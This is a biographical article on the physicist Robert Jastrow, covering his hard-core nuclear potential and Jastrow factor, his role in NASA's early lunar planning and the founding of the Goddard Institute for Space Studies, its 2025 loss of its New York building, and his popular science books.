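# Robert Jastrow: physicist, founder of NASA's Goddard Institute and science writer

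## Nuclear physics and the first years of NASA, 1944–1961

Robert Jastrow (1925–2008) was an American physicist who worked on nuclear forces in his twenties, joined NASA in its first weeks, and in 1961 founded its Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) in New York, which he directed for twenty years. He also wrote popular books on astronomy and the future of intelligence, co-founded a Washington think tank in 1984, and later ran the Mount Wilson Observatory in California. He took his doctorate at Columbia University in 1948, then spent a year at Leiden in the Netherlands and another at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He went on to work at Berkeley and the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, taught at Yale, and joined the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington in 1954.

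He came to physics sideways. At Columbia he was a pre-medical student until a psychologist, Fred Keller, urged him to learn calculus as an aid to research on behaviour. According to Academic Tree's *Robert Jastrow*, the calculus excited him so much that he switched to biophysics and then to physics proper. Arking (2008), in *Robert Jastrow*, an obituary for *Physics Today*, dates his first degree to 1944, while Hansen (2020), in *A Little Story About Dr. Robert Jastrow*, puts it in 1945. (James Hansen, a climate scientist, succeeded Jastrow as director of GISS.)

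Jastrow's thesis adviser was Hendrik Kramers, a Dutch theorist visiting Columbia, and his subject was the Rydberg–Ritz formula, which gives the energy levels of an atom's outermost electron. The formula contains a small correction for how the inner electrons displace the outer electron's wave. In the nuclear problem that made Jastrow's name, one similarly has to infer what happens in a small inner region from the displacement of a wave outside it.

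### The Jastrow potential

By 1949 physicists knew that protons and neutrons attract each other strongly, but only when they are a few femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre). To study the force, they fired one particle at another and counted how many came out at each angle. At high energy, a purely attractive force should mostly cause small deflections. Jastrow, then at Princeton at J. Robert Oppenheimer's invitation, heard a visitor report that neutrons and protons sometimes bounced straight back. In the recollection that Hansen printed, Jastrow compared this to hitting a brick wall.

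That recollection leaves out part of the puzzle. Theorists already had an explanation for why neutrons and protons seem to bounce back when they collide. The two can swap identities as they pass, so a neutron that has barely changed course emerges as a proton. Proton–proton scattering was harder to explain, because swapping two protons changes nothing. Experimenters at Berkeley, using a 340 MeV proton beam, found that protons scattered at nearly the same rate over a wide range of angles, whereas the rate of neutron–proton scattering varied strongly with angle. Physicists also wanted to keep the principle of charge independence, which holds that the nuclear force between two protons is the same as between a proton and a neutron in the same state. Nobody had found a single, purely attractive force that produced both patterns.

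Jastrow's idea was to put a hard repulsive core inside the attraction. In a simple form the potential energy at separation r is

V(r) = +∞ for r < r_c

V(r) = −V₀ e^(−(r − r_c)/a) for r > r_c

Here r_c is the radius of the core, V₀ is the depth of the attraction just outside it, and a is the distance over which the attraction decays.

When Jastrow suggested this in the question period, Oppenheimer replied drily that they were "grateful for every tiny scrap of help we can get". Oppenheimer had a real objection, since a rigid sphere is defined by a distance at a single instant, and in relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. Jastrow calculated the scattering anyway. By his own account, the results fitted the data very well, and Oppenheimer read the paper for the *Physical Review* and withdrew his criticisms. Arking says more modestly that the 1950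 paper reproduced the key features of the measurements.

The core works through its effect on partial waves, the components into which physicists sort an incoming beam by angular momentum. The lowest of them, with no angular momentum, passes through the centre. Leave out the attraction for a moment. Outside the core this wave has the form sin(kr + δ), where k is the wave number, which grows with the particles' momentum, and δ is the phase shift, the amount by which the force has displaced the wave. The wave must vanish at the wall, where r = r_c. This requires kr_c + δ = 0, and hence

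δ = −kr_c

In his 1951 paper Jastrow used a core of about 0.6 fm for pairs whose spins point in opposite directions. When a particle of mass M and energy E strikes an equal particle at rest, the wave number is k = √(ME/2)/ħ. At 340 MeV, k is about 2.0 per fm, so the core shifts the wave by −1.2 radians (roughly −70 degrees). At 10 MeV the shift is only −12 degrees. The attraction outside the core adds a positive shift, which is much larger than the core's at low energy but smaller at high energy, so the total changes from positive to negative as the energy rises.

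This change of sign flattens the proton–proton pattern. Waves with more angular momentum stay further from the centre, miss the core and are affected mainly by the attraction, so their shift remains positive. Once the lowest wave has a negative shift, its interference with these waves reduces the forward surplus and fills in the gap at right angles. A neutron and a proton can also meet in states that the exclusion principle forbids for two protons, and these extra states leave the neutron–proton pattern uneven even though the underlying force is the same.

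Later measurements confirmed that the force becomes repulsive at short range. The lowest wave's phase shift turns negative at a relative momentum of roughly 350 to 400 MeV/c, close to that of the Berkeley experiment. Theorists replaced the infinite wall with a steep but finite repulsion, which also reduced the conflict with relativity.

### Many particles at once

From 1951 Jastrow worked with Herbert York at Berkeley on what he later called nuclear designs, then moved with York to Livermore. Little is recorded about this work. George Michael, a historian of computing at the laboratory, got only a short conversation with him in 1995. Michael's summary, *An Interview with Robert Jastrow*, mentions one trip to New York to use a computer whose make Jastrow had forgotten, one programmer he thought he had hired, and his departure before the end of 1953. Darling's *Jastrow, Robert (1925–2008)*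 lists a year as assistant professor at Yale next, then the Naval Research Laboratory from 1954 to 1958.

In 1955 he published a paper on a problem that his own potential had made worse. The usual first approximation for a nucleus treats each particle as moving independently in the average field of the others, so particles can overlap. If they repel each other infinitely strongly at short range, even a small probability of overlap makes the calculated energy infinite and the approximation useless.

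Jastrow's remedy was to multiply the independent-particle wave function, Φ, by a correction for every pair:

Ψ = Φ × ∏ f(r_ij), taken over all pairs i < j

The function f depends only on the distance between two particles. It is zero inside the core and approaches one when the particles are far apart, so the wave function vanishes wherever any pair overlaps and stays almost unchanged elsewhere. Each pair has its own factor, which makes three factors for three particles and 120 for the sixteen nucleons of an oxygen nucleus. One then adjusts f to make the energy as low as possible, since no trial wave function can give an energy below the true minimum.

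That energy is hard to evaluate because the product ties every particle's position to every other's, so the integral no longer splits into small pieces. Jastrow expanded it in clusters of a few particles at a time, which works best when the particles are far apart compared with the size of the core. The Dutch physicist A. Bijl had written down a similar product in 1940, but it came to be named after Jastrow. Physicists and chemists who compute the properties of molecules and solids by random sampling still put a Jastrow factor into their trial wave functions, mostly to describe how electrons avoid each other. Electrons have no hard core, so for them f only dips at short distances.

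### Where Sputnik's rocket fell

In 1956 Jastrow joined Project Vanguard, the Navy's effort to launch the first American satellite, and began calculating how the upper atmosphere would affect objects in orbit. Drag lowers a satellite into denser air, which increases the drag, so the final descent is quick. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957, he was looking for an easy way to predict where a satellite would come down.

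The rocket that carried Sputnik up also went into orbit, and in early December 1957 reports disagreed about whether it had fallen. The Harvard Crimson's *Sputnik's Rocket May Have Fallen In 879th Circuit* (1957) reported that Fred Whipple, director of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, inferred from the rapid shortening of the orbit that the rocket had fallen on Saturday night. The day before the report, Moscow radio said that the rocket was on its 886th circuit and would be visible again. A New Zealand newspaper story, Press' *Sputnik I Rocket* (1957), gave Moscow's count as 894 circuits by 3 December, while witnesses in Hamburg described an object with a glowing tail that had scorched the ground for more than six feet around its hole.

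By Jastrow's account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the confusion by claiming that the rocket casing had landed in Alaska and that the Americans had it and should give it back. Jastrow calculated the casing's descent from the last radar measurements of its height, and told a scientific meeting in Moscow that it had come down somewhere on an arc between Siberia and China, well away from Alaska. Such a calculation would be expected to give an arc, because an object in low orbit covers about 470 kilometres a minute, so an uncertainty of a few minutes in the time of re-entry spreads the possible landing sites over a long strip of ground.

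The story comes from Jastrow's recollection and his obituary, both about half a century after the event. In the obituary, Arking wrote that the satellite fell three months after launch, whereas Jastrow spoke of the rocket. Jastrow's version seems more likely. The satellite did fall after three months, but newspapers were already asking where the rocket was after two months, and a large rocket stage is a more plausible thing to demand back than a small sphere.

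He also said that the talk brought him to the attention of people planning a civilian space agency, who asked him to join. The talk may have helped, but much of the Naval Research Laboratory's upper-air group also moved to NASA, and Jastrow came with it, according to *Lunar Impact*, a history of NASA's first lunar project (Hall 1977). Jastrow said he joined in October 1958, the month NASA opened. Hall writes that in November, Homer Newell, the official in charge of space sciences, created a Theoretical Division and chose Jastrow to head it. Its first offices were above a furniture store in Silver Spring, Maryland.

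### Urey, Newell and the Moon

Newell wanted the Theoretical Division to do basic research in cosmology, astronomy and planetary science, none of which was Jastrow's field or, for the most part, NASA's. Hall divides the space scientists of the day into "sky scientists", the group Jastrow belonged to, and "planetary scientists". The sky scientists studied the upper atmosphere, magnetic fields and charged particles. They had flown instruments on balloons and rockets for years, sat on the same committees and filled most of NASA's scientific posts. The planetary scientists worked mostly at universities and observatories, where they studied the origin and composition of the Moon and planets but could not get their instruments near them.

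Late that November, Jastrow flew to La Jolla, California, to ask Harold Urey for advice. Urey had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1934 and had since turned to studying how the planets formed. Urey opened his book on the subject to the chapter on the Moon. Weather and movements of the crust have erased the evidence of the Earth's early history, but the Moon's surface still preserves a record of the early solar system. Jastrow later called the Moon the Rosetta stone of the solar system and said that nobody had told him this story in fourteen years of physics.

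A week later Jastrow brought Urey to Washington. They pointed out to Newell that NASA had no firm lunar programme beyond the flights it had inherited from the Defense Department, and Newell agreed that it should have one. Newell said years later that Project Ranger, a series of unmanned spacecraft that began with two test flights in 1961 and first aimed at the Moon in 1962, was in effect born that day. Hall credits the meeting only with the resolve to explore the Moon seriously, which seems right given how much Ranger changed over the following year.

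In January 1959 Newell set up a Working Group on Lunar Exploration. Jastrow chaired it, and its members included Urey, the chemists James Arnold and Harrison Brown, and the geophysicist Frank Press. The Army Ballistic Missile Agency's *Lunar Exploration with Saturn-Boosted Systems* (1959) dates the group's founding to a meeting on 5 February at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, but according to Hall the group had already formed and held its first meetings that month. The members compared missions that would crash on the Moon, land roughly, land softly, or orbit it.

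They preferred an early rough landing, which was more difficult than a crash but could deliver a working instrument in a protective capsule. They most wanted a seismometer, to learn about the Moon's interior from moonquakes. They also recommended a magnetometer and a gamma-ray spectrometer to detect radioactive minerals during the approach, and an X-ray device to analyse the composition of the surface after landing. Newell's superior, Abe Silverstein, approved the list and had it budgeted. Meanwhile, the Army Ballistic Missile Agency studied the more ambitious parts of the programme: a soft landing of a 1,750-pound package using a Saturn rocket, a roving vehicle, and a crewed flight around the Moon.

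JPL, which would have to build the spacecraft, preferred to send them to the planets. Only five of the twelve flights in its April 1959 plan were to the Moon. The engineers reasoned that the Moon could wait because a good launch date for it comes every month, while one for Mars comes about every 25 months.

Soviet successes reversed that reasoning. Luna 1 had flown past the Moon in January 1959, before the working group had finished its recommendations. Jastrow used the flight in his lobbying, and warned Newell that critics would compare a slow American programme with early Soviet achievements. In June Silverstein ordered JPL to drop its 1960 Mars flight and adapt the spacecraft for lunar orbit. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of Apollo's lunar science, NASA headquarters apparently thought that the frequent launch dates gave it the best chance of beating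 the Soviet Union to the Moon. In July NASA's administrator, Keith Glennan, argued to White House, State Department and CIA officials that lunar flights were a way to meet short-term aims set by the National Security Council. They agreed, and the Venus flight was dropped too.

Luna 2 struck the Moon in September and Luna 3 photographed its far side in October. In December Glennan cancelled the rocket that the lunar plans depended on, to save money and improve reliability, and Silverstein gave JPL a new set of flights, which became Ranger, on a different rocket. Silverstein gave priority to close-up pictures and asked JPL only to examine whether it could also land a package of instruments. The stated purpose was to seize the initiative from the Soviet Union as well as to obtain scientific information.

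Jastrow and Urey had won planetary scientists a hearing at NASA and had a list of experiments ready for when money became available. Their arguments alone probably would not have cancelled flights to Mars and Venus within eight months, and the competition that did so also favoured pictures over seismology. Three Rangers carried the seismometer in 1962, but none landed it in working order. NASA then stripped the next Rangers down to television cameras to help prepare for the Apollo landings, although Urey protested that pictures were useful to engineers but of little use to science. After six failures, Ranger 7 sent back the first close-up pictures of the Moon in July 1964, as Hall's history recounts in *Part II. The New Ranger*.

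## Founding and running the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, 1961–1981

While Jastrow was lobbying for flights to the Moon, he also worried about who would do NASA's science. The people who knew most about planets, stars and atmospheres worked in universities, and few of the leading ones wanted to come to a government centre. NASA was also setting up research groups that competed with the universities for money and for room on rockets. Newell (1980), in *The Universities*, a chapter of his history of NASA's space science, recalls that Jastrow was convinced the best minds would come only if the agency created the right atmosphere for them.

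Jastrow started with a fellowship scheme for scientists who already had doctorates, which he proposed to NASA's administrator, Keith Glennan, on 11 December 1958, within weeks of joining the agency. The stipend had to be large enough for them to afford to come. Fellows would choose their own problems, so long as these had some bearing on space. The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, would run the scheme so that applicants would not suspect bureaucratic bias. NASA announced it the following March. It began at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, spread to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and other centres, and gave NASA ties with hundreds of scientists.

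The Theoretical Division still did not attract the people Jastrow wanted, so he set up a small study group in Silver Spring, which visitors could reach easily from downtown Washington and the airport, and hired computing help from outside. Harold Urey came, and the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald stayed for more than a year. Specialists from around the world attended frequent working sessions on subjects such as cosmology and particles and magnetic fields in space, and took away ideas for experiments.

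Silver Spring had too few good doctoral students. Jastrow thought that teaching them kept a researcher alert and was one of the best sources of new ideas. He had good relations with the University of Maryland and Catholic University, but according to Newell, their contributions fell short of the quality he wanted.

### A branch office in New York

On 14 October 1960 Jastrow wrote to Abe Silverstein, who ran NASA's space flight programmes, to propose a centre for theoretical research. In a letter of 13 December he described it as an Institute for Space Studies in New York City, close to Columbia and New York University and within reach of Princeton. Glennan wrote to Silverstein about the proposal the next day and signed his approval on 4 January 1961. NASA's *About GISS* dates the approval to December, probably because of Glennan's letter. The institute opened in May, a few blocks from Columbia.

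NASA expected theorists to work better near leading universities, and hoped the universities would take more interest in its programme. James Hansen, Jastrow's successor, said in Scientific American's *Why Is NASA Shuttering This Iconic Institute in New York City?* that Jastrow wanted a NASA centre that was not a closed campus.

Jastrow and his superiors seriously considered making the institute an independent centre. They decided against it because creating another NASA centre would have been very difficult, and because they doubted that the agency could keep the institute in New York once politicians competed for the site. As a branch of Goddard, it avoided that contest and still had considerable freedom to choose its research.

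Accounts of the institute's size differ. Physics Today's *New Space Study Institutes* (1961), published before the institute opened, announced a planned staff of about fifty, drawn almost equally from astronomy, physics and the earth sciences, plus part-time consultants from nearby universities. Newell describes a permanent staff of half a dozen key researchers, plus secretaries and administrators. Office staff cannot explain the whole difference, since the announcement divided the fifty among scientific disciplines. The fifty most likely included visiting researchers, who made up most of the researchers on site and stayed from a few weeks to a year. The visitors included the Dutch astronomer H. C. van de Hulst and Wolfgang Priester, who had worked out how the density of the upper air varies.

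Visitors also came for the computer. The institute rented a large machine together with programmers, later bought it, and kept improving it. By the end of the 1960s, the institute had an IBM System/360 Model 95, one of only two that IBM built. Visiting university theorists could use the machine and get help from people who knew how to run it, which few physics departments could offer.

The institute also found its students in New York. Jastrow and other members of the institute taught at Columbia, and some supervised doctoral theses there and at other universities. In return, visiting professors lectured at the institute. The institute also spent several hundred thousand dollars a year on contracts for university research that interested both it and the universities.

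In a tribute in NASA GISS's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008), Hansen calls this arrangement the "GISS formula" and says it also includes explaining NASA's results to the public. He reports that in 2005 the institute had 17 civil-service scientists, who published 73 papers that year. The permanent staff had roughly tripled by then but was still small.

### Airlie House

Some of the most eminent American physicists stayed away even after the institute was running. Newell thought them indifferent rather than hostile. Jastrow proposed a meeting between them and the heads of NASA, which took place on 20 and 21 June 1963 at Airlie House, a conference centre in Virginia. Jastrow, MacDonald and others described problems that physicists could now study with rockets and spacecraft. James Webb, who had succeeded Glennan as administrator, listened with his deputy Hugh Dryden, Newell and the director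 of Goddard.

The physicists agreed to keep meeting, and NASA named them its Physics Committee, though they behaved more like a seminar than an advisory board. Robert Dicke, a relativity expert at Princeton, became the first chairman. Newell credits their discussions with helping to get several projects into the flight programme. One was the set of reflectors that Apollo astronauts left on the Moon. Observatories bounce laser light off them to measure the Moon's distance from Earth. Another was a Stanford experiment to detect small effects predicted by general relativity, using very accurate gyroscopes in orbit.

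His third example, Bruno Rossi's work in high-energy astronomy, shows that the committee did not originate all of these ideas. Rossi's colleagues had already used a rocket to find the first X-ray source beyond the solar system in June 1962, a year before Airlie House. The committee did help such ideas reach people with money and launch vehicles.

### Three meetings and Jastrow's part in them

In January 1962 the institute held a conference on the origin of the solar system. Jastrow and Alastair Cameron, an astrophysicist on the staff, edited the papers as a book. Jastrow had taken up the subject only after visiting Urey in 1958, and his main contribution was to bring researchers together and publish their results. Cameron did much more of the theoretical work and published prolifically on how the Sun and planets formed, and on other stars.

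In November 1966 the institute hosted a symposium on the history of the Earth's crust, a subject even further from Jastrow's own research, and none of the evidence presented was his. Geologists were then arguing over whether new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. If it does, the cooling rock should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as a pair of matching stripes on either side of the ridge. Fred Vine presented magnetic evidence of this kind, and Lynn Sykes of Columbia's Lamont observatory showed that the fractures crossing the ridges slipped during earthquakes in the direction that spreading required. The meeting put the strongest evidence in front of the sceptics, but some accounts go a little too far in calling it the birth of plate tectonics, because other researchers worked out the geometry of rigid plates over the next two years.

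In September 1974 Patrick Thaddeus, an astronomer at GISS, led a meeting on measuring the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. His postdoctoral fellow John Mather was among those who discussed building a satellite to do this. NASA launched it in 1989 as the Cosmic Background Explorer (COBE). It showed that the radiation has almost exactly the spectrum of a body at a single temperature, as the Big Bang theory predicts, and Mather shared the 2006 Nobel Prize in physics. Thaddeus, Mather and their collaborators did the science, but Jastrow deserves some credit because his mostly theoretical institute made room for a little experimental astronomy and brought in young researchers with time to think about such a project.

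### Recovering the winds from the temperatures

Jastrow was more directly involved in a study of weather forecasting. To calculate tomorrow's weather, a computer needs today's temperature, pressure and wind over the whole globe. In the late 1960s, balloons supplied these measurements over most populated land but left large gaps over the oceans and the Southern Hemisphere. Satellites could fill in the temperatures, because infrared radiation leaving the atmosphere comes from different heights at different wavelengths, but they could not measure wind this way.

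Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped make the first computer weather forecasts, thought scientists might be able to infer the present state of the atmosphere from a long enough record of temperatures alone. He tested the idea with Jastrow and Milton Halem of GISS in a 1969 paper, *Use of Incomplete Historical Data to Infer the Present State of the Atmosphere*.

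There is a physical reason to expect it to work. Away from the equator, the large-scale wind nearly balances differences in pressure against the effect of the Earth's rotation. Warm air is also less dense, so pressure falls more slowly with height in a warm column than in a cold one. Together these relate the wind to the temperature:

u_top − u_bottom = −(R/f) × (∂T/∂y) × ln(p_bottom/p_top)

Here u is the eastward wind at the top and bottom of a layer of air, p is the pressure there, R is the gas constant for air, and ∂T/∂y is the change in the layer's average temperature per metre northwards. The factor f measures the effect of rotation and is zero at the equator. At 43° north, if the air cools by 1 °C every 100 kilometres towards the pole, the west wind must be about 40 metres per second stronger where the pressure is a quarter of its sea-level value than at the ground.

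The formula gives only the difference between the winds at two heights, so one set of temperatures leaves the wind at the ground unknown. A series of readings adds information because winds move warm and cold air. If the computed wind is wrong, the computation will put the warm air in the wrong place by the next reading.

Nobody had a complete record of the real atmosphere to check the results against, so the experimenters made an artificial one. Jastrow and Halem (1973) describe the method in *Simulation Studies and the Design of the First GARP Global Experiment*. They ran a computer model of the atmosphere and treated the result as the true history, then added random errors to its temperatures to imitate satellite readings. They ran the same model again, sometimes from a different starting state, and replaced its temperatures with the imitation readings at regular intervals. The model calculated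 the winds and pressures, which they compared with the "true" ones.

In the experiments that Jastrow and Halem reviewed, the wind errors fell steadily and levelled off after 10 to 25 days, depending on the size of the initial errors. Readings every six hours gave results twice as good as readings every twelve, so they reckoned that a second satellite would double the benefit. A group at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado found that the frequency of readings mattered less. The readings also had to cover about 85% of the globe each day.

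Large errors remained. The planners of the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international project to improve forecasting, wanted tropical winds accurate to 2 metres per second. In one GISS experiment with temperatures everywhere and surface pressures over land, the global average wind error was 4.7 metres per second. Adding readings from high-altitude balloons over the Southern Hemisphere did not reduce the error, which was then 4.8. Adding surface pressures over the oceans as well would have reduced it by about 1 metre per second. The tropics were likely to be difficult because the Coriolis parameter, f, is small there. At 5° latitude, the same error in the temperature gradient produces a wind error about eight times as large as at 43°.

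The GISS group also got an important answer wrong at first. Using a model borrowed from the University of California, Los Angeles, which divided the atmosphere into only two levels, the group concluded that temperatures plus winds at two heights in the tropics would meet the target. A government laboratory in Princeton found with a nine-level model that they would not, and GISS got results that agreed with Princeton's when it repeated the work with nine levels. Halem, reporting on preparations for real satellite data, called the crudeness of the borrowed model the main limitation of the earlier work.

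A more basic objection is that the experiments tested a model against itself. The real atmosphere does not follow the model's simplified physics, so even accurate real temperatures disturb the calculation. Jastrow and Halem tried to measure this effect using weather maps of the Northern Hemisphere for one February. When they inserted the observed temperatures every twelve hours, the computed winds differed from the observed winds by an average of about 10 metres per second. Artificial data with temperature errors of the same size gave an average wind error of about 8 metres per second. They attributed the difference to the mismatch between model and atmosphere, and said that simulations would always make an observing system look better than it was.

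Charney was therefore right that a history of temperatures contains a good deal of information about the winds, but in practice the winds still had to be measured. The international experiment of 1978–79 used satellites, drifting buoys in the southern oceans and instruments dropped from aircraft over the tropics. Weather services now routinely feed observations into a running model. The original idea was Charney's, and mathematicians still call it Charney's conjecture. Jastrow contributed to the joint experiments and turned them into advice on what to buy.

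### The Lunar Science Institute

In the late 1960s Webb wanted university scientists to make better use of the Moon rocks that Apollo would bring to Houston, and the success of GISS led to the idea of a similar institute there. Many outside scientists thought that the NASA centre in Houston had little interest in science, so Webb looked for one or more universities to run the institute. In 1968 NASA set up the Lunar Science Institute in a mansion next to the centre, and the following year a new association of universities took it over. Like GISS, the institute held meetings, invited visitors and encouraged research.

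Newell says that one could not call the lunar institute a failure, but that its success was uneasy. He mainly blames the budget, which was rising when Jastrow founded GISS and falling by the time the lunar institute opened. In 1961 scientists were also still working out how to deal with NASA, whereas by 1969 some had their own contacts in Houston and did not want another organisation in between. Foreign scientists, most of whom had no such contacts, found the institute very useful. The Houston centre liked having a buffer between itself and the scientists, but resisted when the institute asked for its own research programme and free access to the lunar samples.

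This last difficulty suggests that Jastrow's design had an advantage from the start. Theorists need desks, colleagues and a computer, which GISS could provide without asking its parent centre for anything scarce, while the lunar institute needed rocks that somebody else controlled. Newell leaves open how much of GISS's success was due to Jastrow himself, and comparing two institutes founded seven years apart cannot settle the question. Newell had backed the New York proposal, so he was not neutral, but his explanation of the lunar institute's troubles is specific enough to be convincing.

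### Climate research and the loss of the building

GISS moved in 1966 to Armstrong Hall, a Columbia building at Broadway and West 112th Street, and was still there when Hansen became director in 1981. Hansen had studied Venus, whose thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat, and this led him to study the same effect on Earth. His group built its climate model from the one GISS had developed for its weather work. Jastrow had served on a National Academy of Sciences panel on climatic variation in the 1970s, but he later disputed much of what climate scientists concluded. Under Hansen, who testified to Congress about human-caused warming in 1988, climate became the institute's main work. Hansen says the small permanent staff made it easy to change direction. The working model of the atmosphere that Jastrow left behind must also have helped.

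Hansen retired in 2013, and Gavin Schmidt took over the following year. On 24 April 2025 NASA told the staff to leave Armstrong Hall by the end of May. In Axios' *Trump administration set to shutter iconic research center in New York* (2025), a NASA spokeswoman attributed the decision to a government-wide review of leases to increase efficiency. The lease cost about $3 million a year and was due to run until August 2031, according to Space.com's *Trump administration cancels lease for NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies lab*. Staff told Scientific American that leaving would save nothing, because another federal agency held the lease from Columbia and would keep paying. They also said 130 scientists had to move out just as a renovation costing more than $6 million was nearing completion. Schmidt said an outside panel commissioned by NASA had concluded the year before that staying was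 the most efficient plan.

GISS lost the building on 31 May 2025. As a branch of Goddard, it had come through the budget cuts of the 1970s more easily than the lunar institute, but it also meant that people higher up made the decision about its premises. Schmidt said that by the time GISS heard of the decision, it was "a done deal". That November, *NASA Goddard Building Closures Draw Scrutiny* (McKenzie, 2025) reported a union's statement that NASA was still paying the rent. It also described a leaked plan by Jared Isaacman, then the nominee to head NASA, that listed GISS among sites with opportunities for "deletion, consolidation" or standardisation. Isaacman replied that the press had misread parts of the plan and that he had never recommended closing centres.

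The parent centre lost 40% of its workforce in 2025, and Congress ordered an independent assessment (Cartier, 2026, *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission*). The National Academies published it on 4 December 2026. The assessment committee called on Goddard's leaders to rebuild trust and warned that the centre's budget for research of its own choosing had fallen from $25 million a year earlier in the decade to $5 million (Smith, 2026, *National Academies*).

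GISS has survived as an organisation. In March 2026 its staff were working remotely with no new building, and the government still owed Columbia the rent, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*. Its scientists have kept publishing in 2026, and NASA GISS's *About GISS* still lists it as a NASA laboratory in New York with ties to Columbia.

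## Popular books, television and the forecast of machine intelligence

Jastrow thought scientists who live on other people's money owe them the results. Arking, a former student, explained that this meant knowledge as well as useful technology, because Jastrow saw science as part of culture, like music or sport. While running GISS, Jastrow wrote for publications as different as *Foreign Affairs* and *Cosmopolitan*. Arking credits him with a dozen books and more than a hundred television appearances. The reference entry *Jastrow, Robert* lists seven books he wrote or co-wrote between 1967 and 1989, including one on missile defence, so the dozen probably includes collections he edited.

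Jastrow did most of his television work for CBS. The National Space Society credits him with hosting more than 100 of the network's programmes on space, though Hansen says only that he appeared on them. He also appeared on NBC with the rocket designer Wernher von Braun for the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The *Today* show invited him back for the tenth anniversary of the first Moon landing.

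### Atoms from exploded stars

His first popular book, *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* (1967), began as a series of television lectures. The 188-page book goes from the birth of stars and planets through amino acids and DNA to human evolution.

The title refers to two late stages in a star's life. A star shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. When the hydrogen in its core runs out, the core contracts and heats up. The star swells into a red giant and begins to fuse helium into carbon and oxygen. A star like the Sun then sheds its outer layers and leaves a white dwarf, a hot remnant about the size of the Earth. A much heavier star makes elements up to iron, explodes, and scatters them into the gas from which later stars and planets form. In a New York Times article, Jastrow (1977) concluded that the atoms in human bodies were made in stars that died long before the Sun existed. Hydrogen, which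 makes up about six in ten of the body's atoms, is an exception because it is older than any star.

R. Hobart Ellis Jr, the editor of Physics Today, reviewed the book in April 1968. He thought it was neither shallow nor ponderous, though so short a book on so large a subject could easily have been either. He praised its concise sentences and well-chosen metaphors. Many chapters ended with pages of photographs, whose long captions summarized the argument for readers who had skipped it. Ellis suggested that physicists worried about falling enrolments could learn from the book's sales.

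The book also drew some readers towards science. The astronomer Phil Plait wrote in *Robert Jastrow, 1925* (2008) that he had read it as a child and was sure it had influenced him, though he disagreed with Jastrow about religion. Hansen tells of a high-school student from Long Island who read it in 1967 and turned up at GISS without an appointment to ask about a career in astronomy. Jastrow called out from the next room to send him in, talked to him for half an hour, and had other scientists show him round.

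With Malcolm Thompson, Jastrow wrote a textbook, *Astronomy: Fundamentals and Frontiers* (1972), for the growing number of college students who took astronomy as their only science course. It started with the stars, went on to galaxies and came to the solar system last, whereas most such books started with the calendar and the planets and worked outwards. Richard Berendzen, who reviewed the second edition alongside three competing textbooks for Physics Today in 1975, called it the most unusual of the four. He found the chapters on the Earth, the Moon and life in the cosmos especially exciting, but pointed out that the order put Newton's universal law of gravitation under "Laws of the Solar System". He expected the book to attract some professors and repel others. It evidently attracted many, since a magazine in 1978 introduced Jastrow as having written one of the most widely used astronomy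 texts in the United States.

*Until the Sun Dies* (1977) covers much of the same ground as *Red Giants*, with more about human evolution and the possibility of life elsewhere, including the results of the two Viking landers' search for life on Mars. The Dartmouth astronomer Delo Mook found it readable and up to date but not as good as *Red Giants*. In *After the Big Bang*, Mook (1978) objected mainly to Jastrow's claim that the chain of cause and effect ended abruptly at the Big Bang and that scientists could never hope to explain what led up to it. He replied that some were already trying, and that cause and effect may well continue past a point where we lose the information needed to follow them.

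### The first cause

Jastrow made this passage the subject of his next book, *God and the Astronomers* (1978). Astronomers had shown that the universe began at a definite moment, so it is natural to ask what caused it. But the universe was extremely dense and hot in its first moments. *God and Astronomy* reprints his conclusion that the shock must have destroyed every particle of evidence about the cause, so more work would not help.

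He also described how much his colleagues disliked the idea of a beginning. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Authors* (1979) picked out his quotation from the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who called the idea repugnant. Jastrow ended with a line that religious writers still quote, about a scientist who climbs the last peak of ignorance and is "greeted by a band of theologians who have been sitting there for centuries".

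Jastrow was an agnostic. In *Scientist Caught Between Two Faiths*, a 1982 interview in Christianity Today, he said that an answer about God or purpose would have to come through revelation or insight, which he had not had. Asked at the end whether a creator had played a role, he said that the presence of what anyone would call supernatural forces was "now, I think, a scientifically proven fact". He added that he did not think such forces could ever be known scientifically, and that the real question was whether the universe had a purpose.

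The remark about proof is stronger than his own argument supports. If all the evidence is gone, scientists cannot show that the cause was either natural or supernatural. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar objection that year in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the Big Bang might have wiped out the traces of an earlier universe, but that our inability to reconstruct such a universe is no reason to think there was none. Gould thought that the search for God might be legitimate but was not part of science.

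Later work also weakened the claim that every trace had been lost. Around 1980 cosmologists proposed that the universe had expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second, before the hot phase that Jastrow described. The theory predicts slight unevenness in the microwave background. In 1992 COBE, the satellite that Mather and others had discussed at GISS, measured variations of about one part in 100,000. If the theory is right, some evidence survived the heat, though it does not extend back to a first cause.

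By 1995, when he took part in the PBS television discussion *Collision Between Science and Religion*, Jastrow had a more consistent position. He called himself a committed reductionist, meaning he thought the whole was equal to the sum of its parts, and said that science and theology did not overlap at all. He thought denying that the universe has a purpose was as much a statement of faith as affirming it. Yet he still found it hard to believe that life could have developed from simple to intelligent forms without direction. He had asked in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) whether this development was directed, but now he said that science could not answer the question.

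### Silicon intelligence

Jastrow's forecast of thinking machines first appeared in *Natural History* in 1977, and People's Computer Company (1978) reprinted part of the article in its magazine for computer hobbyists. He gave a shorter version in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay for *Time*, and returned to the subject at the end of *The Enchanted Loom*.

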